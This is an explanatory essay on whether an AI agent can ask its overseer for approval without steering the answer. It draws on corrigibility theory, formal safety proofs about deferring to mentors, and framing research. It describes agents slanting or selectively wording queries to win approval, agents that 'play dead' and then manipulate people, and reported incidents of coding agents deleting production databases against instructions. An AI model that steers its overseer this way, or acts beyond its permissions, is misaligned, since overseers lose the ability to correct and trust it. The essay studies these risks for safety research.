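# Whether an AI agent can ask its overseer a question without influencing the answer

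## What an AI agent does when it asks its overseer

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it do things like run code, send messages or change files, whereas a plain chatbot can only write text. Under many proposals for keeping agents safe, an agent that is unsure what to do asks a human and then does what the human says. This human is the overseer, the person or group with the right to instruct, correct or stop the agent. How the agent writes the question can change the answer, even though the rule seems to leave the decision with the overseer.

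Suppose an engineer tells an AI agent to tidy the customer table in a company's database before a release. The agent finds a column that none of the company's programs seems to use. It holds old discount codes for 4,000 customers. Deleting the column would finish the job, but the deletion couldn't be undone because there is no recent backup. The agent can't tell whether the engineer meant "tidy" to include deleting this data, so it stops and asks for approval.

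The agent now has several choices to make about its question. It could ask "Remove an unreferenced column?" or "Permanently delete discount records for 4,000 customers?", which describe the same command. It might offer only yes and no, or add the option of copying the column elsewhere first, which would take an extra hour. It also needs a default in case nobody replies, either going ahead after an hour or leaving the column alone. It must then decide which facts to report. A search of the code found no reference to the column, but the access log shows that an unidentified account read it last month. The agent could report either fact or both, but it will have to leave something out because the log runs to thousands of lines. Finally, it must decide whether to ask at ten to five on Friday with the release waiting, on Monday morning, or after it has already done three hours of work that assumes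 the column will be deleted.

A query consists of the wording, options, facts and default that the agent puts to the overseer in one request, and when it asks. Framing is presenting the same facts or options in different words, order or format, which an agent can do without lying. Selective disclosure is saying only true things while choosing which truths to say or find out.

Coding agents already make these choices in large numbers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines why the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stops work. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, the most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches the agent had proposed. Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11% were to get approval before acting. An AI model classified the stops, so the exact percentages may be inaccurate.

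### Why developers want agents to ask

Developers build agents that ask questions mainly because people seldom say exactly what they want and because some mistakes cannot be undone. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user tells it to "clean up my desktop". When an instruction looks mistaken or conflicts with what the user seems to want, OpenAI wants the assistant to lean towards asking before it does anything that could do damage.

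Whether an agent should ask depends on both how unsure it is and how hard a mistake would be to undo. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that the engineer wants the column deleted. A correct deletion saves an hour of work, and a wrong one takes 30 hours to repair. Deleting without asking then has an expected value of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 30, a loss of 0.55 hours. Asking takes ten minutes (0.17 hours) of the engineer's time, and a correct answer removes the risk, so the expected value is 0.95 × 1 − 0.17, a gain of about 0.78 hours. If the agent could instead repair the mistake in an hour, deleting without asking would gain 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 hours, and the question would not be worth the interruption. The benefit of asking also depends on the engineer answering correctly, and the answer depends partly on the question.

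In 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with all its backups. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the outage lasted 30 hours. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reported that the agent had been told not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. A year earlier, an agent from Replit, a maker of coding tools, had deleted a live database during a code freeze. Nolan (2025) reported that it did so despite explicit instructions to wait for human approval. Both agents failed to ask, but it is harder to check afterwards how well they would have asked.

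Asking about everything is no solution either. OpenAI warns that repeated confirmations of trivial actions could train users to approve every request automatically. Some programmers prefer fewer checks because this saves time, Fortune (2026) found. Anthropic reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who have had 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupt it more often, so they have not stopped watching. With fewer routine approvals, more depends on the agent's judgement of when to stop. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests it has some sense of its own uncertainty, though Anthropic adds that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

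Even a question recommended as a good example involves choices that could influence the answer. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails. The recommended reply points out that deletion could be hard to undo, proposes to "take a safe approach" by archiving the emails, and asks whether that sounds good. The reply is sensible, but it spells out one option, calls it safe, and invites the user to agree.

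An agent defers when it lets the overseer's answer settle what it does. (In formal work on asking for help, an overseer who takes over from the agent is called a mentor.) Deference is stricter than taking advice. An agent that treats the engineer's "no" as one more piece of evidence, and deletes the column anyway because it is confident enough, has consulted the engineer but not deferred. Deference only begins when the answer arrives, so an agent could obey every answer it received and still have heavily influenced those answers.

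### Corrigibility and the incentive to shape the answer

Researchers saw this danger early, in connection with a more drastic kind of answer, the order to shut down. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) used the title word for an agent's willingness to accept outside correction, and defined it by four conditions. First, the agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. Second, it "must not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers". Third, it tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers that they are broken. Fourth, it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) still starts from these four conditions before narrowing the subject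 to the first. For an agent that asks questions, the second condition matters most, and it is the hardest to make precise.

Soares and colleagues included it because an agent with a goal of its own will often gain by influencing the people who can stop it. They show this in a small model. The agent acts, the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent receives one payoff, *v*, if it carries on undisturbed and another, *c*, if the programmers stop it. It can also take some step that costs it χ but raises the chance of carrying on from *p* to *p* + δ. The step pays whenever

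δ × (*v* − χ − *c*) > *p* × χ.

The left side is what the agent gains by carrying on more often, and the right side is what it loses in cases where it would have carried on anyway.

The same calculation applies to a request for approval. Suppose the database agent scores 10 for finishing the job and 2 for standing down, and the engineer approves a plain query half the time. The agent's expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. Slanting the query takes effort, which lowers the score for finishing to 9, but it raises the chance of approval to 90%, so the expected score is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3. The agent can prefer the slanted query without any ill will towards the engineer, simply because it scores higher when the engineer approves.

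Raising *c* until the agent does equally well either way removes the incentive in this simple model. If *c* is raised further, the agent gains by getting itself stopped, and in the worst case it does harm on purpose so that the programmers press the button. Carey and Everitt (2023) point out in *Human Control* that even an exactly indifferent agent need not have any incentive to make sure that it receives correct instructions. Such an agent would have no motive to slant its query or to write a good one.

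Soares and colleagues reject two other obvious remedies. The first is to make the agent uncertain about its goal, so that it has a reason to learn from people. In their deliberately crude example, an agent seeks to maximise people's inner satisfaction but does not know what produces it. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people. It learns from human objections only about the questions its designers left open. The second remedy is to penalise deception and manipulation directly. An agent that still gains from its programmers' false beliefs then has a reason to search for ways of producing them that the penalty's definition does not cover, and the definition matters more the better the agent is at searching.

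### How a query changes what the overseer believes

Some of a query's effect on the overseer runs through belief, and probability gives a way to measure it. A prior belief is the probability that a person gives to a claim before seeing some piece of evidence, and a posterior belief is the probability after seeing it. Bayes' rule connects the two. For a claim *H* and evidence *E*,

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*E*).

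Suppose an engineer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that something still uses the old discount column. Out of 100 such columns, 10 would be in use. A code search finds 8 of those 10 and comes back empty for the other 2 and for all 90 unused columns. Only 2 of the 92 empty searches are for columns in use, so if the agent reports an empty search, the engineer's estimate should fall from 10% to about 2%.

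The access log is the other piece of evidence. Suppose it shows reads by an unidentified account for 5 of the 10 columns in use, and for 5 of the 90 unused ones, where somebody was only looking around. An engineer who hears only about the log should raise her estimate of the chance that the column is in use from 10% to 50%. If she hears about both the search and the log, she should end at about 17%, provided that the two go wrong independently. If she takes each report at face value and approves deletions only when the risk is below 5%, she will approve after hearing about the search alone and refuse in the other two cases, even though every report is true and her reasoning is correct each time.

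Other parts of a query fit this scheme less well. Asking at ten to five on a Friday, or setting a default that takes effect after an hour, can change the overseer's answer without providing any evidence about the column.

### Influence, steering and manipulation

Influence is any effect of the query on the answer, wanted or not. Much of it is the purpose of asking. If an engineer learns from the query that there is no recent backup and refuses for that reason, the query has helped her. Some of it is accidental, as when the agent lists the options alphabetically and she picks the first one.

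An agent steers its overseer when it chooses a query because of the answer it expects to get. For example, it steers if it predicts that "remove an unreferenced column" will get a yes and "permanently delete" will get a no, and picks the first phrase for that reason. The alphabetical list also influenced the engineer, but the agent did not choose it to get a particular answer.

Manipulation is generally agreed to be an objectionable kind of influence, but there is no agreement on a more exact definition. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its models, defines it as influencing people through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency. In *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), Kenton, Everitt and colleagues found no widely accepted theory of manipulation. They used a broad working definition that does not require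 intent, so an agent could manipulate its overseer without trying to steer the answer.

Whether an agent can steer its overseer without manipulating them is also disputed. Suppose the database agent strongly suspects that a billing system depends on the column, and says so in the first line because it expects the warning to make the engineer refuse. It has chosen its words for their effect, but most engineers would be grateful for the warning. The literature on shutdown contains the same disagreement. The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks for an agent that tries neither to prevent nor to cause the pressing of its shutdown button. Thorstad drops the second requirement, because it may not be bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. Soares and colleagues concede a related problem with their own formula. An agent that takes extra trouble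 to build a safe successor, and thereby reassures its programmers, also lowers the chance of a shutdown, but nobody would call that manipulation.

Carey and Everitt put the requirement in a single phrase: a corrigible agent follows the overseer's instructions "without inappropriately influencing them". Almost everything depends on the adverb. It would be easy to give it a meaning if one way of asking had no influence at all, because any departure from that query could then count as interference. So the questions come in this order:

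1. Does a neutral query exist, one that leaves the overseer's answer as it would have been without the agent's choices?
2. If none exists, can anyone still define what it is to ask without manipulating?
3. If that cannot be done either, what is an agent's deference to the answer worth?

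## What safety proofs about deferring assume about the question

Several researchers have proved that an agent that defers to a trusted mentor can learn to perform well while avoiding disaster. In their proofs, the agent asks for help by handing control to the mentor, who chooses the next action before the agent resumes. This request contains no words, so the agent can't slant it. Real agents seldom ask this way, and the guarantees become weaker once the agent has to write a message.

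### Why an agent would let a mentor explore for it

The proofs are about reinforcement learners, agents that learn from experience which actions bring high reward. Such an agent has to try things out, and it can recover from some mistakes but not others. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example in which an agent has two actions. One always gives a reward of 1, and the other leads to a trap, a state in which the reward is 0 forever. If the agent does not know which is which, no algorithm can guarantee that it will avoid the trap.

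Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a much more general result in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. An agent that is sure to end up acting optimally in any environment a computer could simulate must keep trying everything, because one more attempt might bring high rewards for ever. Unless the real environment does offer near-perfect rewards for ever, the agent will eventually destroy itself or become too incapacitated to do so.

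Their remedy is to let a mentor do the exploring. They tested this on a simulated 10 × 10 grid with hidden traps, using a mentor that knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. The agent deferred on about 7% of its steps. It collected more reward than the mentor or any of three agents that explored for themselves.

### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, added caution to this design. Their agent has a large set of world-models, each of which gives probabilities for the next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far and the agent's next action. It also has a set of mentor-models, which predict what the mentor would do. It starts with a prior probability for each model and updates these with Bayes' rule. At every step it then does the following:

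1. It ranks the world-models by posterior probability and keeps the likeliest ones until their combined probability exceeds a fixed share, β.
2. It considers every policy, meaning every rule for choosing actions, and finds the policy's lowest expected reward in any of the world-models it kept. It selects the policy for which this worst case is highest. Call that worst-case value *Y*.
3. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, in proportion to their posterior probabilities, and calculates the expected reward if that mentor acted in that world. Call this *X*.
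4. It draws a positive random number, *Z*. If *X* > *Y* + *Z*, or if *Y* = 0, the agent defers and the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

All rewards lie between 0 and 1, and later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

Suppose the database agent has β = 0.95 and three world-models. In the first, which has a probability of 90%, nothing uses the old discount column and deleting it is worth 0.9. In the second, which has a probability of 7%, the billing system depends on the column and deleting it is worth 0. The third has the remaining 3%. Leaving the column alone is worth 0.6 in every model. The agent keeps the first two models, which have a combined probability of 97%. Across these two, the worst case is 0 for deleting the column and 0.6 for leaving it alone, so the agent's own policy is to leave it alone, and *Y* = 0.6.

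Now suppose the agent draws the first world-model and a mentor-model in which the engineer deletes the column. Then *X* = 0.9, and the agent defers if *Z* is below 0.3. If *Z* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, it defers 15% of the time. An agent with β = 0.85 would keep only the first world-model and delete the column without asking.

The main safety theorem covers any event *E* that has not happened yet, provided that a program could detect it within certain limits on time and memory. Imagine a world-model μ*E* that matches the real world exactly until *E* happens and gives zero reward for ever afterwards. If its prior probability is *w*(μ*E*), then with probability at least

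1 − (1 − β) / *w*(μ*E*)

the agent never causes *E* for the first time by its own choice. Either the mentor causes it or it does not happen.

The proof works because μ*E* predicts exactly what the real world does until *E* happens, so no earlier observation can favour the true world-model over μ*E*. If β is high enough, the agent always keeps μ*E* among its models. Any policy that would cause *E* at the next step then has a worst case of zero. The agent either prefers another policy or finds that every policy has a worst case of zero, in which case it defers. Designers do not have to describe *E* to the agent, or even think of it, because the set of world-models already includes a μ*E* for every event that is simple enough to detect. But the agent has to be extremely cautious. If μ*E* has a prior probability of one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999999.

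Cohen and Hutter also prove that the probability of deferring falls to zero over time, and that the agent's own policy ends up at least as good as the mentor's. They do not say how long either takes, and nobody could run the agent with a realistically large set of models.

The theorem rules out a catastrophe only if the mentor would not cause it. A corollary is that, as β approaches 1, it becomes almost certain that the agent never takes an action the mentor would never take. If a tired engineer would delete the column even one time in a thousand, the corollary does not exclude deletion.

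### The Golden Handcuffs agent

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar result with a simpler design. Instead of looking for a worst case, their agent maximises its ordinary expected reward, averaged over every environment that a program could simulate, with more weight on simpler ones. It is cautious because it considers rewards as low as −*L* possible, where *L* is a large number that the designers choose, even though real rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore sees little to gain and a great deal to lose from trying anything new.

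Suppose the agent gives probability *p* to a future in which every reward is −*L*. Since no reward exceeds 1, its expected value is at most

(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−*L*) = 1 − (*L* + 1) × *p*.

If *L* is 999, a 0.2% suspicion of permanent ruin is enough to bring this down to −1.

The agent hands control to a mentor in two cases. The first is a safety hand-over, in which a mentor chooses the next action whenever the best expected value the agent can find is −1 or lower. The second is a random hand-over that lets the mentors explore. At step *t*, with probability *t*^(−1/3), the agent picks a mentor at random and lets it act for ln *t* / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the factor that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the agent has a one in ten chance of starting a random hand-over of about 12 steps at step 1,000. At step 1,000,000, it has a one in a hundred chance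 of starting one of about 23 steps, so mentors still act nearly a fifth of the time. This share approaches zero as *t* grows. The expected number of safety hand-overs over the agent's lifetime is finite.

The capability result is a regret bound, a limit on how far the agent falls behind its best mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the sum of the agent's squared expected shortfalls over the first *T* steps grows no faster than *T*^(2/3) × ln *T*, apart from constants. The average shortfall per step therefore shrinks towards zero. This improves on the pessimistic agent, for which there was no rate.

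Their Corollary 6 is the safety result. Let *K*(*E*) be the length in bits of the shortest program that can tell whether *E* has just occurred. There is a constant *C* such that if

*L* ≥ 2^(*K*(*E*) + *C*),

the agent's own policy never causes *E* before a mentor does. Each extra bit needed to describe a catastrophe doubles the *L* needed to exclude it, so a 100-bit description requires an *L* of at least about 10^30 × 2^*C*. Unlike the 2020 theorem, this guarantee is not merely probable and does not depend on how complex the real environment is. The agent still can't be computed, and it avoids good novelties along with bad ones.

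### A query with no content

In the definitions of these agents, a query is only a binary variable, which Cohen and Hutter set to 1 if the agent defers and 0 if it does not. Related proofs make the same assumption. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), the agent asks when its situation is unlike any it has met before, and the mentor responds by demonstrating an action. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), which presents an earlier version of this model, states explicitly that the mentor has a fixed policy.

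| Work | How the agent asks | What the mentor's action depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | One special action, ⊥ | The true current state |
| Cohen and colleagues | A switch | The complete history |
| Cohen and Hutter | A switch | The complete history |
| Plaut and colleagues | A switch | The current state |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | A switch, for one or more steps | The complete history |

The history is the full sequence of actions, observations and rewards since the agent started. For the database agent, it would include the code search and every line of the access log. The mentor's action depends on this whole history, so the agent gives no summary that could mislead by leaving things out. The agent also doesn't word the question, list options or set a default. It decides only when to ask, by comparing expected rewards or following a random schedule, and doesn't consider when the mentor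 would be easiest to persuade.

This simplification is reasonable for showing that an agent can learn without dangerous experiments, but agents ask very differently in practice. Besides leaving out the question's text, the proofs have the mentor take over and act. Real overseers mostly choose between plans the agent has proposed, and offering such a choice was the most common reason Claude Code stopped in Anthropic's sample.

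Approving a plan safely is harder than acting safely. Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions only because they are complex and unfamiliar, and might not recognise them as dangerous. An engineer would never think of a twelve-step migration that corrupts the backups on step nine, so the proofs could safely assume she wouldn't carry it out. But she might approve it if the agent described it clearly and asked.

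### The guarantee when the agent writes a message

A small change to the model shows how much depends on the empty query. This is an illustration, not a published theorem. Whenever the agent defers, it now sends a message *m* from a set *M*(*h*) of messages it may send after the history *h*. The mentor sees only the message. Let π(*a* | *h*) be the probability that the mentor takes action *a* after seeing the history, and π(*a* | *m*) the probability after reading the message.

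With the empty query, *E* probably never happens if

π(*a* | *h*) = 0 for every history *h* and action *a* that would bring *E* about.

With a written message, and no further assumptions about how the agent writes, the condition becomes

π(*a* | *m*) = 0 for every such *h* and *a*, and for every message *m* in *M*(*h*).

The first condition is that a fully informed mentor would refuse. The second is that the mentor would refuse no matter which permitted message the agent sent her. The guarantee now excludes only what meets this second condition.

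In the earlier example, the engineer refuses the deletion if she hears about both the code search and the access log, but approves it if she hears only about the search. The reachable answers, meaning those that some permitted query would get from this overseer at this time, therefore include both yes and no. The original guarantee would have excluded the deletion because she refuses when she knows everything, but the restated one does not, even though every message is true.

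You could also leave the theorems as they are and redefine the mentor. Suppose the agent follows some fixed rule *f* that turns each history into a message. The rule and the engineer together form a single policy,

π′(*a* | *h*) = π(*a* | *f*(*h*)),

which takes in the complete history and produces an action, as the proofs require. If the agent's mentor-models include this combined policy, both sets of results apply to it without any change. But the mentor that everyone has to trust is now partly the agent. The performance guarantee changes its meaning in the same way. The agent will do at least as well as the engineer does when she knows only what the agent has told her.

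Asking rarely does not remove this weakness, because one misinformed approval sets a precedent. Once the mentor has caused *E* and the rewards have continued, the pessimistic agent has evidence against μ*E*, the model that kept it from causing *E* itself. The Golden Handcuffs agent gives up its caution more slowly. Corollary 6 has a more general form, in which the agent's own policy can cause the *n*th occurrence of *E* only if

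*n* × (log₂(*n* + 1))² > *L* / 2^(*K*(*E*) + *C*).

If *L* is a thousand times the minimum, mentors must have caused *E* 36 times before the agent's own policy can cause it. A standard message that misleads the engineer in the same way every week would reach that count within a year.

Part of both guarantees still holds when the mentor sees a message instead of the history, because the proofs that the agent's own policy won't be the first to cause *E* assume nothing about how the mentor decides. The further inference from "only the mentor could cause *E*" to "*E* will not happen" no longer holds.

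### Planning as if the agent would never hand over

Both agents also lack one motive for steering the mentor, because they ignore the chance that a mentor will take over later. Each agent values a policy by the reward it would bring if the agent followed it for ever. Cohen and Hutter's agent maximises the worst-case value, and the Golden Handcuffs agent maximises the average value. Ebtekar and Cohen say that the Golden Handcuffs agent optimises "as if it would never yield to a mentor".

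Soares and colleagues described an agent that gains by giving something up to raise its chance of carrying on. An agent that plans as if it will always carry on lacks this incentive because it treats carrying on as certain, so giving something up to influence the mentor is never worthwhile. An agent with no plan to influence the mentor would also be hard to accuse of manipulation on accounts that require intent. By contrast, the agent in the off-switch game, another formal model of deference, does take the human's decision into account.

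But neither design includes a component that writes messages. Designers who add one must give it a way to choose between messages. Suppose it maximises the same expected reward. If it predicts that one message will get a yes and another will get a no, it will send whichever it expects to lead to more reward. The new component would then be steering the answer, even though the rest of the agent still planned as if no mentor existed.

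Ebtekar and Cohen describe another way the motive can return, in a similar agent that plans as if its shutdown button did nothing. If this agent learns that its operator expects the button to work and would scrap the agent otherwise, it may "play dead" when somebody presses the button. Because playing dead reduces its reward, it may then try to persuade people or gain power over them. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their own agent to be more robust because an internal trigger starts the hand-over, rather than a person.

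An agent affects the choice its mentor faces even if it has no wish to influence her. The safety results assume that the mentor would never cause *E*, whatever situation the agent has created by the time it defers. But the database agent might spend three hours rewriting reports so that they no longer work with the old column, and then defer. The engineer then has to choose between deleting the column and breaking the release. Even with the complete history in front of her, she may choose something she would have ruled out that morning.

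Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge this limit. Their guarantees depend on mentors who never cause a bad event, and they say researchers must study how feasible this is when each mentor "inherits the past actions of other policies". In the most serious case they mention, the agent has already built a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then takes over the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.

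## The argument that no question is neutral

The safety proofs leave out the wording of the query, but an agent that writes to its overseer can't. It could still avoid influencing her if some query were neutral. A short argument suggests that no such query exists:

1. Every query has some wording, supplies some facts and options, and arrives at some time.
2. The overseer's answer sometimes depends on these things.
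3. An agent that asks has to pick one query from the many it could send.
4. So the agent's pick sometimes helps determine the answer.

The third premise looks the easiest to deny, because designers could give the agent a fixed form to fill in and so choose most of the query themselves. The agent would still choose what goes in the blanks and when to send the form. Even the empty query in the safety proofs arrives at a particular time. The second premise is a psychological claim, and experiments support it.

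The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is true in general only if it means that the agent can't avoid selecting a query. The agent doesn't always influence or bias the answer. Suppose the database agent asks whether it may publish the customers' home addresses. The engineer will refuse however the agent phrases the question, so its selection doesn't affect her answer.

Bias requires more than influence, because a biased answer has to differ from some baseline, such as the answer the overseer would otherwise have given. Few people would call her answer biased if she refused a deletion because she had learned there was no backup.

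### Reachable answers

Whether the agent's selection matters depends on which answers are reachable. If *Q* is the set of permitted queries and *A*(*q*) is the answer the overseer would give to query *q*, the set of reachable answers is

*R* = { *A*(*q*) : *q* in *Q* }.

If *R* has only one member, the agent can't change the answer by asking differently. Otherwise, the agent's choice of how to ask determines which answer in *R* the overseer gives, whether or not the agent knows this.

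*Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (Hausman, 2022) describes a long-time vegetarian who is unlikely to order a steak, whatever the menu looks like. But when she chooses among unfamiliar vegetarian dishes at a Chinese restaurant, her preference might depend on the company, the time of day or even the menu's font. Whoever prints the menu therefore has no influence over whether she eats meat, but may have a lot of influence over which dish she orders.

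The set of reachable answers also depends on which queries the agent may make. In the discount column example, the agent can get either answer if it may report the code search alone, but only "no" if it must also report the access log.

Oversight can be poor even when only one answer is reachable. An engineer who habitually approves everything will say yes to any query, so the agent can't influence her answer. Let *b* be the baseline answer, by whatever standard one prefers. If *b* is in *R*, some permitted query would get it, and the agent could in principle avoid bias by finding that query. Bias is unavoidable only when *b* is not in *R*, as when the engineer should refuse but approves everything.

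Real people are less predictable than this, so it makes more sense to ask how likely each query is to get a yes, and how much that likelihood differs between the agent's best and worst wordings.

### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, showed how large this gap can be. They gave short classroom questionnaires to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. The students had to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. Two groups read different descriptions of the same programmes:

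| Group | Certain programme | Risky programme |
|---|---|---|
| 152 students | 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | 1/3 chance that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will (28%) |
| 155 students | 400 people will die (22%) | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that 600 people will (78%) |

Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal in other groups, including university faculty and physicians.

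Each student saw only one version, so the experiment does not show directly how many would have answered differently if they had read the other one. But if the two groups were otherwise alike, 72% of people would choose the certain programme under the first wording and only 22% would under the second, so an asker could get either answer from at least 50% of people by choosing the wording. The share could be as high as 94%, if nobody would choose the certain programme both times.

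Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each extra life saved or lost matters less to them than the one before. The word "saved" makes 600 deaths the reference point, so saving 200 people for certain seems better than a one-third chance of saving 600. The word "die" makes zero deaths the reference point, so 400 certain deaths seem worse than a two-thirds chance of 600.

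Telling people both that 200 will live and that 400 will die tends to weaken the framing effect. But the combined version is still another wording, and it has to put one number first. Nothing shows that the answer people give to it is the one they had before they were asked.

Some ways of asking are clearly better than others, though. In another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of the 150, 73% took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together amount to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% took the opposite pair, which amounts to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and is therefore $10 better in either case. When another 86 people were shown the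 two combined bets side by side, all of them chose the better one.

An agent that asks its overseer to approve two steps separately could therefore get a pair of answers that the overseer would never give if asked about both together. It would be odd to call the two ways of asking equally biased, since everyone who saw the totals agreed on the answer.

### Whether the answer exists before the question

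The disease problem doesn't show whether the students had a preference before they read it. If they did, at least one of the wordings led to an inaccurate answer from students who would switch, and a neutral question would be one that measured the existing preference accurately. If they formed a preference while reading, the wording had no earlier preference to distort.

Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, argues that people often form their preferences while answering. He begins with a story about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they "ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks the third umpire's view fits the research best.

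Much of his evidence comes from bets. He and Sarah Lichtenstein ran one experiment in a Las Vegas casino. One bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other was a long shot, with a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each bet was worth 9 chips on average. When people chose between the bets, they split about evenly. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each one, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the long shot higher.

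Choosing and pricing are supposed to measure the same preference, but here they gave opposite results. People gave the most weight to the probabilities when choosing and to the amounts of money when setting prices. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments to discredit the finding, but to their surprise the reversals persisted. Later researchers eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. An overseer who rules on a one-off deletion gets no such practice. She might choose to delete a column when the agent offers her two options, yet put a high value on keeping it when the agent asks how many hours of work it is worth.

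Preferences formed in this way can also be short-lived. Simon et al. (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they made a decision and then returned to where they started, within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. An engineer could approve a deletion and no longer have the preference behind her approval by the time the agent has finished.

Even if people construct many of their preferences, some answers are still plainly mistaken. Hausman gives the example of Gertrude in *Hamlet*, who drinks wine without knowing it is poisoned. She preferred drinking wine to going without, but she did not prefer to poison herself. An engineer who approves a deletion because she wrongly believes there is a backup makes the same kind of mistake, and the agent could have prevented it. If she knows all the facts and still answers differently when the wording changes, it is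 much harder to say which answer is mistaken. Hausman doubts that people have a consistent set of preferences underneath the ones they express, so in such cases there may be no true answer for the agent to find.

There is a philosophical case that it can be rational to value the same option differently under different descriptions. Psychologists and economists usually treat any response to framing as irrational, because they hold that the description of an outcome should not affect how much we value it. But consider Aeschylus's *Agamemnon*, in which the king must sacrifice his daughter or abandon his fleet. He would rather obey the goddess Artemis than fail his ships and people, and would rather fail them than murder his daughter. He knows that obeying Artemis and murdering his daughter are the same act. Yet each description brings out a real reason, and someone who considered only one of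 them would understand the decision less well. On this view, nobody can consider an option without describing it somehow.

This defence applies only to people who know that the descriptions are equivalent. In experiments like the disease problem, people typically don't notice the equivalence, and they tend to revise their answers when somebody points it out.

People can also have good reason to respond to wording, because they can learn something about the speaker from it. A coach who says a player misses 60% of his shots probably thinks less of him than one who says he makes 40%. If the agent writes "permanently delete", the engineer may reasonably infer that it considers the deletion risky. Her answer would then depend on the wording without any error on her part, as long as the agent's choice of words matches what it knows.

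### The valet and the photographs

The disease problem changes the wording but not the facts. *The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018) gives an example in which somebody also has to select the facts. An ageing billionaire who wants to divide his money among his grandnephews asks his valet for the family photo albums, to look through while he decides what to put in his will. He won't have time to see them all, so the valet could change his decision by putting a few flattering or unflattering pictures of one grandnephew on top.

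Armstrong regards this as clearly manipulative and says that a representative cross-section would be much better. But the valet still has to decide what the photographs should represent. Suppose the albums contain 600 pictures of one grandnephew, whose mother loved taking photographs, 300 of another and 100 of a third. A sample of 60 could include 36, 18 and 6 of them, in proportion to the albums, or 20 of each. The valet could defend either sample, and the billionaire might write a different will depending on which one the valet showed.

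Armstrong suggests that it would be better still for the valet to ask the billionaire what criteria he wants to use, and to choose photographs relevant to them. But the answer to this question may also depend on how the valet asks it. Suppose the billionaire claims to care only about kindness, but the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it after some coaxing. It isn't obvious whether the valet should coax him or, if he doesn't, whether he should still consider flattery when choosing the photographs.

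The valet has even more power if the billionaire wants to leave his money to charity but has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good. If he asks the valet to teach him, the valet could emphasise administrative costs, health or animals, and each would fit what the billionaire already believes. Armstrong concludes that an agent can't settle cases like this without working out much of what people value.

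Asking an overseer how she would like to be asked therefore has the same problem, since the wording of that question can also influence her answer. It may still help, because that answer may depend less on wording than her decision does. An engineer whose decision about the discount column changes with the wording might still insist, however she is asked, on being told whether anyone has read the data recently.

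### Whether unavoidable influence excuses steering

In *Libertarian Paternalism*, Thaler and Sunstein (2003) made a parallel argument about choice architecture, the arrangement of the circumstances in which people choose. In their example, the director of a company cafeteria discovers that the order of the food affects what customers take. She could arrange it to make them better off, arrange it at random, or try to make them as obese as possible. Since the food has to go in some order, Thaler and Sunstein think she should choose the order that is best for the customers.

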